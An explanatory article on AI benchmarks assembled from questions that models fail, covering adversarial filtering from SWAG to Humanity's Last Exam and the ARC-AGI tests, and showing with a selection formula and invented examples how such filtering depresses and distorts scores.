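# Benchmarks built from questions that AI models fail, and what their scores say about AI weaknesses

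## Why do benchmark builders keep the questions that models get wrong?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which a system's answer matches the official key, so a model that gets 820 of 1,000 items right scores 82%. To interpret an accuracy score, readers also need to know the score expected from blind guessing (25% on a multiple-choice test with four options) and, where the builders measured it, how well people do on the same items.

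Many benchmark builders try to collect questions that represent a subject or skill. Others test candidate questions on current models and publish only the ones the models get wrong, or write only the kinds of questions that models do badly on. Scores on these benchmarks start low partly because of how the builders chose the questions, so they are hard to interpret as evidence of what AI can and cannot do.

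### Saturation

Benchmark builders began keeping the questions that models get wrong because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on software for building benchmarks, describes a cycle in which researchers adopt a dataset, models improve until they score very highly on it, and someone builds another. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

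Models have been saturating benchmarks sooner. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial NLI* that models took around 15 years to reach near-human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 7 years to surpass humans on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. The builders of GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, thought the methods of the day could not solve it, but models saturated it within a year (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021, *Dynabench*).

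Suppose five models score between 93% and 96% on a 1,000-item test, so the best and worst differ by 30 items. Because the items are only a sample of those that could have been chosen, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-point lead may be due to chance. A builder deciding what to fix next has only a few dozen failures to study, and some of those may be the fault of the question. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 "wrong" answers by Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, on an older language test called MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one.

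### Three kinds of selection

*Filtering against models* means removing the questions that one or more models answer correctly. For example, a team might gather 1,000 chemistry questions (the pool) and test a language model (the filter model) on all of them. If the model answers 700 correctly, the team deletes those and publishes the other 300. The filter model will score zero on the published test if it repeats its answers, even though it answered most of the pool correctly.

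Adversarial collection is a form of filtering in which people write questions while watching a model try to answer them. For example, a writer might ask which of two trains arrives first, and the model answers correctly. She then moves one departure to just before midnight, and the model gets it wrong. Only the second version goes into the benchmark.

*Design against known weaknesses* means writing the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong, without testing each question on a model. Suppose researchers have noticed that models miscount overlapping shapes. They write 200 puzzles about overlapping shapes and decide which to keep without running a model on any of them. Some of the puzzles may turn out to be easy, and the method doesn't guarantee that any particular model will score zero.

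For the *human solvability check*, the team with the overlapping shapes gives each puzzle to five volunteers and keeps the ones that at least three of them solve. This weeds out puzzles that are impossible or badly worded. It doesn't make the remaining puzzles hard for models, so builders who want a test that is easy for people and hard for models have to combine it with another method. Of the two best-known recent examples, Humanity's Last Exam filtered expert questions one by one against models, while the ARC-AGI-2 paper describes visual puzzles that were designed against known weaknesses and checked on people, but not filtered against language models.

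### From SWAG to Dynabench

SWAG, published in August 2018, introduced a procedure called adversarial filtering. Each of SWAG's 113,000 items gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings, and the task is to pick the ending that fits. For example, if a woman on a stage has just sat down at a piano, the right ending has her putting her fingers on the keys.

When building *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) were worried about annotation artifacts, which are stylistic patterns in the answer options, such as length or favourite words, that let a model pick the right one without understanding the situation. They used a language model to write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, then chose among these with an ensemble of four simple classifiers designed to detect style. In each pass, they trained the ensemble on a random 80% of the items and tested whether it could distinguish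 real endings from generated ones in the other 20%. They replaced generated endings that the ensemble easily identified with ones it misclassified, and repeated the process until its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the result. The filter replaced only wrong endings, so each caption and its true ending stayed in the dataset.

People answered 88% of SWAG questions correctly, while the best model the team tried scored below 60%. Two months later, Google published BERT, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia and books. *BERT* (2018) reports that the model scored 86.3% on SWAG, compared with 85.0% for a human expert and 88.0% for five annotators combined, though both human scores were measured on only 100 questions.

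In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG by training and testing it on altered copies of the benchmark. With the opening of the caption deleted, BERT still scored 74.8%. With the opening deleted and the words of every ending in random order, it scored 60.4%, which it could not have done by picturing the scene. A good part of its success therefore came from traces of style that the four simple classifiers had missed. The team then built a new benchmark, HellaSwag, using GPT, an early OpenAI model, to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, to filter them. They also added how-to articles from the website WikiHow to the video captions. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on HellaSwag, and people scored 95.6%.

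Extrapolating from the models of the day, Zellers and colleagues also estimated that human-level accuracy would take a billion GPU-hours of pretraining, or over 100,000 years on a single graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. BERT-Large's entry on their leaderboard for the test is dated 19 May 2019. By 25 July, 67 days later, RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT from Facebook, had reached 85.2%, closing more than three quarters of the gap between BERT-Large and people. The rest took much longer. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 85.5% for GPT-3.5 and 95.3% for GPT-4.

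Adversarial NLI, from October 2019, used human writers instead of machine-written options. In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a short passage and a statement and has to decide whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Nie and colleagues gave each writer a passage and a target label and asked for a statement that the model would mislabel. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and kept trying until the model failed or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten in later rounds). Other people then checked the label, and only confirmed failures went into the test sets.

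The target in round 1 was a BERT-Large model that scored 91.3% on SNLI, an older test of the same skill. It scored 0% on round 1, by design. RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same two older datasets, got 47.6% of those items right. For rounds 2 and 3, the team used sets of RoBERTa models, retrained each time on the data from the earlier rounds. They drew one model at random for every attempt in an effort to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. These models scored about 20% on the round collected against them, below the 33% expected from guessing.

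Later models improved more slowly here than on HellaSwag. In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports at most 39.7% on round 2 for a model with 530 billion parameters. In November 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six models from Meta and Mistral on round 3, and none scored above 70%. These were base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the result doesn't show how well the strongest systems of the time would have done.

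Dynabench, launched by Kiela's team at Facebook and several universities, turned adversarial collection into an ongoing service. Anyone with a web browser could try to fool a current model on one of four tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment, or hate speech detection. The target models changed as models improved. For question answering, the first targets were BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and an older system called BiDAF, followed by a RoBERTa model trained on the failures from the first round. Because the targets change, there is no single score for a later model to pass. Kiela and colleagues instead report the share of all collected examples that human checkers confirmed as model errors, which ranged from 33% for language inference to 44% for hate speech.

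### The builders' reasons

The most obvious reason is that hard questions leave room for scores to rise. A benchmark on which the best model starts at 45% can track years of improvement that one starting at 92% could not. Nie and colleagues asked whether they could make a large benchmark that lasts longer, and proposed collecting a new round of questions whenever models saturate the current one. The motive has not changed much since. Alice Gatti, who worked on Humanity's Last Exam at the Center for AI Safety, explained in Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence* that models were "routinely 'acing'" earlier tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, which made progress harder to measure.

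Builders also distrust high scores. Nie's team trained a RoBERTa model that saw only the statement. Without the passage, it should have had to guess, but it scored 71.8% on SNLI. Crowd workers had evidently phrased true and false statements differently, and the model had learned the phrasing. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the same model scored between 29% and 33%, no better than guessing. Filtering drops the items a model gets right, so it removed those the model could solve from surface cues, as its defenders hoped. But it also removes items the model solves by sound reasoning, because the procedure doesn't distinguish between the two.

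A third motive is to find failures cheaply, with mixed results. Automatic filtering is cheap, which is partly why Zellers and colleagues recommended it for SWAG. Human writers cost more. Kiela's team put the price of an Adversarial NLI example at close to $1.00, against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Failures also became rarer as the models improved. About 18% of the examples in round 1 were confirmed model errors, but only 8 or 9% were in rounds 2 and 3, so each usable test item in those rounds took roughly a dozen examples. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge the expense but expect each failure to be worth more than an ordinary item, because it shows developers what to repair and because a harder test may stay useful for longer. They add that worst-case performance matters more than average performance if a system is to do critical work among people.

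Zellers and colleagues distinguish between solving a dataset and solving the task it represents. They propose that once models solve HellaSwag, researchers should build another dataset in the same format, using the newest models as filters. They would consider the task itself solved only when nobody can build such a dataset any longer.

Perhaps nobody can meet that standard. Sam Bowman, a language researcher who gave a talk against the practice, points out that people would also fail a test built from their own mistakes. If an accountant gets 50 sums wrong out of 5,000, she scores zero on a test made of those 50. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman concludes that the absolute score on such a test is meaningless as a measure of performance. He also argues that making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it more representative of the skill. He doesn't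 object to searching for failures, which he thinks is promising for training models and analysing their behaviour.

Bowman criticizes tests made entirely of one system's failures. His argument is weaker against a benchmark designed around a weakness, where no item had to be one that a particular model got wrong, and a human solvability check at least shows that some people can answer the items. Even in the case he criticizes, a low score shows that somebody collected a few hundred or a few thousand questions that the models of that date got wrong. It doesn't show what share of all questions of that kind a model would miss, or, by itself, whether the next model will miss these ones too. If the best model scores 10% on a new benchmark of this kind, the score alone doesn't show how much of the missing 90% is due to the model and how much is due to the way the builders picked the questions.

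## How were Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC-AGI tests made?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 hard questions in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in 2025.

The ARC-AGI tests are visual puzzles and small video games that people can solve without specialist knowledge. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which builds them, designed puzzles around known AI weaknesses and removed some older puzzles that simple search programs had solved.

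### Writing and filtering Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the exam's questions. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author of the paper. These rewards gave writers good reason to keep looking for questions that models would fail.

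Each writer supplied a question, its answer and a detailed explanation. The answer had to be short and was not supposed to be findable with a simple web search. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. About 24% of the final questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, and the rest require an exact answer, such as a number. About 14% include an image.

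Before a question could go forward, an automatic check ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The check also ran questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that couldn't process images. GPT-4o then compared each response with the official answer. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, because a model can pick the right option by luck.

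For example, suppose a chemist writes a text-only question whose answer is 7. Five of the six models get it wrong, but o1-preview answers 7, so the question fails the check. If she submits the same question as multiple choice with five options and again only o1-preview gets it right, it passes.

Writers could also revise a question after seeing how the models answered it. Phan and colleagues encouraged revisions, such as changing the number of answer options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. HLE was therefore made partly by adversarial collection, like Adversarial NLI, and not only by filtering a finished pool of questions.

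The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. More than 80% of attempts therefore didn't produce such a question, but the models couldn't necessarily answer that share of the experts' questions. A writer who tried three versions of a question before the models failed may account for three attempts, and some attempts may have been drafts that nobody would have wanted in an exam. Measuring how good the filter models were before the selection would require each model's accuracy on all the distinct questions, which the attempt count doesn't provide.

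People with graduate degrees in the relevant field then reviewed the 13,000 questions, scoring each from 0 to 5 and suggesting improvements. Each question received one to three reviews. In a further round, the organizers and the most careful reviewers picked the best questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

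The organizers knew that models can fail questions that don't test advanced knowledge, and they designed the review to catch such questions. The scoring guide for the last round assigned a low grade to "Easy questions models got wrong", a category that also covered sums that are hard only without a calculator. The instructions for the earlier round were more lenient. They called for graduate-level questions but allowed easier ones if the model had failed them.

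Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, and experts have since disputed some of the official answers. After the release, the organizers looked for questions that a web search could solve. They flagged any question that a model answered correctly only when it had search tools, and people then checked the flagged questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Phan and colleagues found that the leading models scored similarly before and after this step. The removal probably matters more for systems that can search the web, because it took out questions that such systems had answered correctly.

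### The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan's team ran eight models on the finished exam. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini couldn't process images, so the team tested them only on the questions without images.

| Model | Used to filter questions? | All questions | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 4.6% |
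| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | – | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | – | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues write that the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are "partially by design", because they tried to remove questions that existing models could answer.

The filter models still scored above zero, mainly because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose o1 has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem each time it tries. It will probably fail during the check, so the problem goes into the exam, and o1 then solves it on about one in ten later runs. The rule for multiple-choice questions also let in some that one filter model had answered correctly. Phan's team left such questions in instead of filtering repeatedly, and they warn that small changes near zero are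 not strong evidence of progress.

The instructions to reviewers suggest two more reasons. The automatic check sometimes marked correct responses as wrong, and reviewers, who were supposed to catch these cases, may have missed some. Reviewers also tidied up formulas and asked for text in place of images where possible. The instructions note that models often get questions right after such changes, so some final questions may have been easier than the drafts that models had answered incorrectly.

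Some models scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Of the questions, 24% are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a person who guessed on those and left the others blank would score at most 4.8% on average. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 all scored less than that.

The exam was clearly also hard for models that weren't used to filter the questions. On the text-only questions, which all eight models took, the four filter models averaged 4.8% and the other four averaged 7.9%. The gap should have been far larger if the filter had only caught the quirks of the four models in it. Grok 2, which wasn't in the filter, scored lower than the filter models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. One plausible explanation is that models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so a fifth model will often fail a question that four others failed.

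The averages don't show how many points a model lost because of the filter, since the two groups also differed in ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Of the four filter models in the table, only o1 is a reasoning model.

A comparison of o1 with o3-mini is fairer, since both are OpenAI reasoning models and the tested versions were dated within two months of each other. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 5.6 points higher, largely because of its lead in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%). The two tied in computer science, and o1 did better in chemistry and the humanities. If o1 had fallen behind only because it was used to filter the questions, one might expect it to trail in most subjects. The pattern fits o3-mini simply being better at mathematical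 problems. The filter could still have lowered o1's score, because o3-mini may have been weaker in chemistry and the humanities, which would hide any advantage it gained there from not being used in the filter.

A better test would give all eight models both the final exam and a random sample of the questions from before the filter. If o1 and o3-mini did equally well on the sample but o1 did worse on the exam, the filter probably caused o1's lower score.

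Phan and colleagues interpret the low scores as a large gap between models and human experts, but they report no scores for people. Each question writer knew the answer to their own question, but a specialist in hummingbird anatomy would probably fail most of the mathematics. The exam compares one model with the combined knowledge of nearly a thousand people, on questions they chose partly because models got them wrong.

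The selection also affects a second result in the paper. Phan's team asked each model how confident it was in its answers and measured the mismatch between that confidence and its accuracy. This calibration error was between 73% and 89% for all eight models, and the team concluded that the models don't recognize when a question is too hard for them.

Removing the questions that models answered correctly probably made the models look more overconfident than they were. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. On a test made up of only the 200 questions it got wrong, it would still be 80% confident but get none right. Real models may well be overconfident on hard questions too, but testing them on their own failures exaggerates the problem.

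The team didn't expect the scores to stay low for long. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

### The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. In a very simple puzzle, the rule might be that scattered blue squares drop to the bottom of the grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with up to ten colours. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

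Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) state their aim in *ARC-AGI-2* as "easy for humans, hard for AI". They began developing the benchmark in late 2021 to fix problems with the original ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. One problem was brute-force program search, in which a programmer writes a list of simple operations, such as mirroring a grid or filling in an enclosed area, and a computer tries combinations of them until one works on every sample pair. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step combinations and a million three-step ones, so a computer can try all the short combinations but not all the long ones.

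In a 2020 contest on the original puzzles, the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden set, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by variations on this kind of search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the puzzles might test computing power more than abstract reasoning. For the new version, they wrote puzzles with larger grids, more objects and more rules, so that short combinations of operations would rarely solve them.

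They also wrote puzzles of the kinds that newer AI systems found hard. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) names three:

- *Symbolic interpretation.* Part of the grid works like the legend on a map. In one puzzle, small rectangles with different numbers of holes show which colour to give to larger shapes with the same number of holes. AI systems looked for symmetries and reflections, but didn't treat the rectangles as symbols.
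- *Compositional reasoning.* Several rules apply at once and affect each other. One puzzle requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape.
- *Contextual rules.* The same rule works differently depending on some detail. The solver might have to stack shapes on the left or the right according to the colour of their outlines.

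ARC Prize found that the same systems could consistently solve puzzles with only one or a few overall rules. Most puzzles in the original ARC-AGI were like this, and the designers moved away from them in ARC-AGI-2. A low score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore evidence that a system has difficulty with puzzles that combine rules, but it doesn't measure performance on grid puzzles in general.

To make sure that people could solve the puzzles, the team recruited 407 members of the public and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final evaluation sets, and at least two had to solve it, so a puzzle could qualify even if most people who tried it failed. The team also removed overlap by looking for any two puzzles that a single program could solve.

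Chollet and colleagues report no step in which they removed puzzles because language models had solved them. They did filter ARC-AGI-2 against older programs. According to ARC Prize's announcement, the team removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that entrants had solved in the 2020 contest. This should lower those entrants' scores the most. Icecuber, the program that won the contest, scored 17.0% on the original benchmark and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. It was almost certain to fail the old puzzles that remained, because the team had removed the ones it solved. The rest of the drop comes from the new puzzles, which the team designed to resist programs of its type.

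It is less clear how ARC Prize used its tests of modern AI systems when building ARC-AGI-2. The foundation says on the dataset's web page, *ARC-AGI-2*, that it used "existing AI testing" as well as human testing to make the public and private sets equally difficult. It could have done this by moving puzzles between sets without dropping any. No frontier reasoning system had solved any of the example puzzles in the announcement, so the foundation had evidently tried those systems on some puzzles before the launch. It doesn't say that it dropped any puzzle because a model solved it.

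One of the launch scores suggests that the old puzzles carried over into ARC-AGI-2 were far from a random selection. An early version of OpenAI's o3, run with relatively little computing power, had scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI. ARC Prize used the carried-over puzzles to estimate that it would score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. If those puzzles had been typical of the originals, the estimate should have been near 76%.

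Removing the puzzles solved in the 2020 contest can't easily explain such a large drop. Even if o3 had solved all the 49% that the contest entries solved, it would have needed to solve about half of the others to reach 75.7%. This calculation is rough because the percentages come from different sets of hidden puzzles and ARC Prize had only partial results for o3. Still, the builders seem to have carried over puzzles that were unusually hard for o3, whether or not they chose them for that reason.

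The other launch scores were also close to zero. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3%. ARC Prize's March 2025 announcement gave o3-mini 0.0% at its high setting, while Chollet and colleagues list it at 3.0% as of May, a difference of three or four puzzles out of 120. Chollet and colleagues don't generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, so the ranking of models at launch had little value.

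### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games. As the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. A player might press a key, notice that a block moves, and only later discover that the block has to reach a certain corner. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

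The foundation set up its own studio to make the games. Developers couldn't copy existing games or use letters, numbers, familiar objects or conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public then tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level the first time they saw it. If fewer did, the game went back to its developer for changes. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and published a benchmark of 135, 110 of them private.

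The developers also tested the games on a computer that pressed buttons at random. They rejected a level if random play would beat it more than once in 10,000 tries, although they were more lenient with the opening levels, which serve as tutorials. This is a very weak filter. It removes levels that a player can win by luck, which would only slightly lower the score of a model that understood the game.

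More capable AI agents also influenced the design. In July and August 2025, ARC Prize released three games to the public, kept three others hidden and held a contest for agents. The best entry learned to predict which actions would change the image, and scored 12.58% on the hidden games. After reviewing the contest, ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to beat by random search and planned to make later games more resistant to it.

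The foundation reports no rule that excluded a game because a frontier model had solved it. A team at Duke University wrote a harness, software that runs around a model and helps it keep track of earlier moves. A model using this harness solved all three public preview games, and the foundation kept them in the public set. However, the official scores come from private games, which the foundation designed to be harder than the public ones and different from them.

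At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. The scores depend on how many actions a model takes, so they are not the share of games it won. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If a person completes a level in 10 actions and a model completes it in 100, the model gets 1% for that level.

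To save money, the foundation also stops a model after about five times as many actions as the human player used. A model that finished every level of every game just before that limit would score only about 4%, since one fifth squared is 0.04. Part of the gap between 0.50% and 100% therefore comes from the scoring formula rather than the choice of games.

Scores can also depend on the conditions of play. For official scores, the foundation gives a model no extra tools and only a short prompt that tells it to win but not how. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% under these conditions and 97.1% with the Duke harness, which helped with its memory and strategy. In another, it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation argues that a harness written with particular games in mind shows how clever its programmers are, and that a generally intelligent system should manage without one. That is a reasonable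 objection to counting the 97.1% as a sign of general intelligence. But with the harness, the model played the first game almost as efficiently as a person, so its zero there didn't mean that it was unable to play the game even with help.

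## Why does a filtered test give a low score to a capable model?

Suppose a model answers 72% of a large pool of questions correctly. If a builder makes a test from only the questions that the model has failed four times, it may score about 10% on that test. The score drops because the builder has removed most of the questions the model can answer, not because the model has become worse or any question harder. A short formula gives the size of the drop.

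### The selection formula

A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so let p(i) be the probability that the filter model answers question i correctly on a single run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p(i))ᵏ. If the filter keeps only questions that the model fails four times in a row, a question it answers correctly half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of being kept, while one it answers correctly 2% of the time has a 92% chance.

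*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression to calculate how much a model gains from repeated attempts. The model solves question i at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p(i))ᵏ. The average of this probability over all questions is called pass@k. A filter that removes every question solved in any of k runs therefore removes a share of the pool equal to the filter model's pass@k.

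Now let q(i) be the probability that a new model answers question i correctly. In a large pool, its expected score on the kept questions is very close to:

expected score = Σ q(i) · (1 − p(i))ᵏ ÷ Σ (1 − p(i))ᵏ

Σ means "add up over every question in the pool". The bottom sum is the expected number of questions that survive the filter, and the top sum is the expected number of those that the new model answers correctly. The score is therefore a weighted average of the new model's chances of answering each question, where the weight is the question's probability of surviving the filter. If several models do the filtering, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam, the weight is the product of their probabilities of failing the question.

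Filtering lowers a new model's score only if that model tends to fail the same questions as the filter model. If its successes were unrelated to the filter model's, it would score the same on the kept questions as on the whole pool.

### An invented pool of 10,000 questions

In this invented example, a pool contains 6,000 easy questions, 3,000 medium ones and 1,000 hard ones. The filter model has a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly, 50% for each medium one and 2% for each hard one, so its expected score on the pool is 72.2%.

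| | Easy | Middling | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Kept after one failure | 300 | 1,500 | 980 | 2,780 |
| Of these, right on a re-run | 285 | 750 | 20 | 1,055 (38%) |
| Kept after four failures | 0 | 188 | 922 | 1,110 |
| Of these, right on a re-run | 0 | 94 | 18 | 112 (10%) |

If a builder requires one failure before including a question, the unchanged model scores about 38% on the resulting test. Requiring four failures lowers its score to about 10%. Hard questions make up a tenth of the pool but 83% of the four-failure test.

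Three more invented models take the four-failure test. One is a weaker predecessor of the filter model, and the others are its next two successors.

| Model | Easy | Middling | Hard | Score on the pool | Score on the four-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 80% | 20% | 1% | 54.1% | 4.2% |
| Filter model | 95% | 50% | 2% | 72.2% | 10.1% |
| First successor | 99% | 80% | 10% | 84.4% | 21.8% |
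| Second successor | 99.5% | 95% | 60% | 94.2% | 65.9% |

Each model improves on the one before, by 18, 12 and 10 points on the pool and by 6, 12 and 44 points on the filtered test. The largest gain on the pool came with the smallest gain on the filtered test. Someone who saw only the filtered scores would probably conclude that little happened for two generations and that the second successor was then a breakthrough.

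The jump at the end is real, since the second successor can answer about 500 more of the hard questions than the first. That may matter a great deal to somebody who needs those answers, but the test measures progress on the hard questions and very little else.

The filter model answers 1,810 more questions in the pool correctly than its predecessor does. Of these, 900 are easy, 900 are middling and 10 are hard. The four-failure test almost certainly contains no easy questions, so about half of the improvement can't show up in the score.

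The filtered test also doesn't measure losses on the removed questions. If a developer damaged the first successor so that it got only half of the easy questions right, its score on the pool would fall from 84.4% to 55%, but its score on the filtered test would stay at about 22%.

### Regression to the mean

With a one-failure filter, the filter model scores 0% on the run that decides which questions stay and 38% on the next run. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a repeat measurement to fall closer to the average after an unusually high or low result. For example, if a teacher puts the ten lowest scorers on a quiz into a catch-up class and gives them a similar quiz before the first lesson, their average will probably rise, because some of them had a bad day on the first quiz.

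The filter model sometimes fails questions it can usually answer. Of the 2,780 questions it failed once, 300 were easy, and it gets 285 of those right when re-run. Its score on the kept questions doesn't return to 72.2%, because they are harder on average than the full pool. A filter that keeps only questions the model failed four times leaves fewer that it failed through bad luck, so the re-run score rises only to 10%.

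This rebound can look like progress. If the builder of the one-failure test publishes the 0% and the developer then releases the same model under a new name, the renamed model will score 38%. A fairer baseline is the filter model's score on a fresh run.

Schröder (2026) describes a similar effect in *The Frontier Must Grow*, where he trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short computer programs print. His exam contained 889 programs that the model had failed four times. When he tested the original model again, it got 12 right, while four separately trained copies got between 92 and 131 after one round of training. On a fresh, unfiltered exam, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

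Schröder concludes that selection produced most of the first gain. The training probably changed which programs the model got right without making it much better overall. But the two exams drew on different sets of program templates, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Independent runs and the mix of difficulties

The invented example treats each run as an independent draw. This poorly describes a model under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, so four runs of such a model filter out hardly more questions than one run.

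In the extreme case, the filter model gets the same result on each question every time, so it always fails the same 2,780 questions. All of them stay in the benchmark whether the builder requires one failure or four, and the model scores 0% on them. It may still answer some of them correctly if they are worded differently. In the same paper's tests with random sampling, a model was more likely to get at least one correct answer from five different wordings of a question than from five tries at a single wording.

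Most models probably fall between these extremes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, where 0 means a model has the same chance of passing every problem and 1 means it always repeats its result on a given problem.

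The intraclass correlation shows how far a score will rebound. For a one-failure filter, the selection formula simplifies to:

re-run score = accuracy on the pool × (1 − intraclass correlation)

The correlation in the invented pool is 0.47, which gives the 38% in the table. With the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues found, a model that scored 72.2% on the pool would score about 18% on a re-run of the questions it failed. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across their models, which would put the re-run score from 30% down to 4%. They measured this on one set of problems, mostly with a setting that keeps randomness low, so other tests may give different values. Still, the invented example probably exaggerates how much a model's score rises on questions it failed once.

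The filter model's score on the filtered test also depends on the mix of difficulties in the pool. Even a strict filter can't bring that score near zero unless the pool includes questions that the model almost never gets right. Suppose the builder replaces the 1,000 hard questions with middling ones, so that the pool has 6,000 easy and 4,000 middling questions. The model's score on the pool rises only from 72.2% to 77%, but the four-failure test now consists of 250 middling questions, and the model scores 50% on it instead of 10%.

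Schaeffer and colleagues found that some real tests do contain such questions. They analysed attempts by Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. A small fraction of the problems had extremely low chances of success, and these determined how the average success rate changed once the number of attempts was large. In a different task, getting models to comply with harmful requests, attacks on one model eventually succeeded with every prompt, so a filter that ran for long enough would have removed them all.

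### When models fail the same questions

A new model's score also depends on how much its failures overlap with the filter model's. Suppose again that the filter model always repeats its result, and that each later model correctly answers every question the earlier ones did, and some others. The filter model and its predecessor then both score 0% on the 2,780 kept questions. The first successor gains 12.2 of the 27.8 percentage points that the filter model missed on the full pool, so it scores 44% on the kept questions. The second successor scores 79%.

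In this version, the test scores don't reflect any progress made before the filter model. After that, each point gained on the pool adds 3.6 points on the test. The curve still starts flat but no longer jumps suddenly at the end, so its shape in the original example depends on that example's assumptions.

Suppose instead that each model fails its own random selection of questions at each difficulty level. The predecessor scores 20% on the kept questions and the filter model scores 0%, although the filter model is much better on the pool. The successors score 57% and 83%. Bowman calls this a ranking artifact, a predictable pattern in the order of models that doesn't come from their ability.

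Real models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, versus 33% for random choices. Agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

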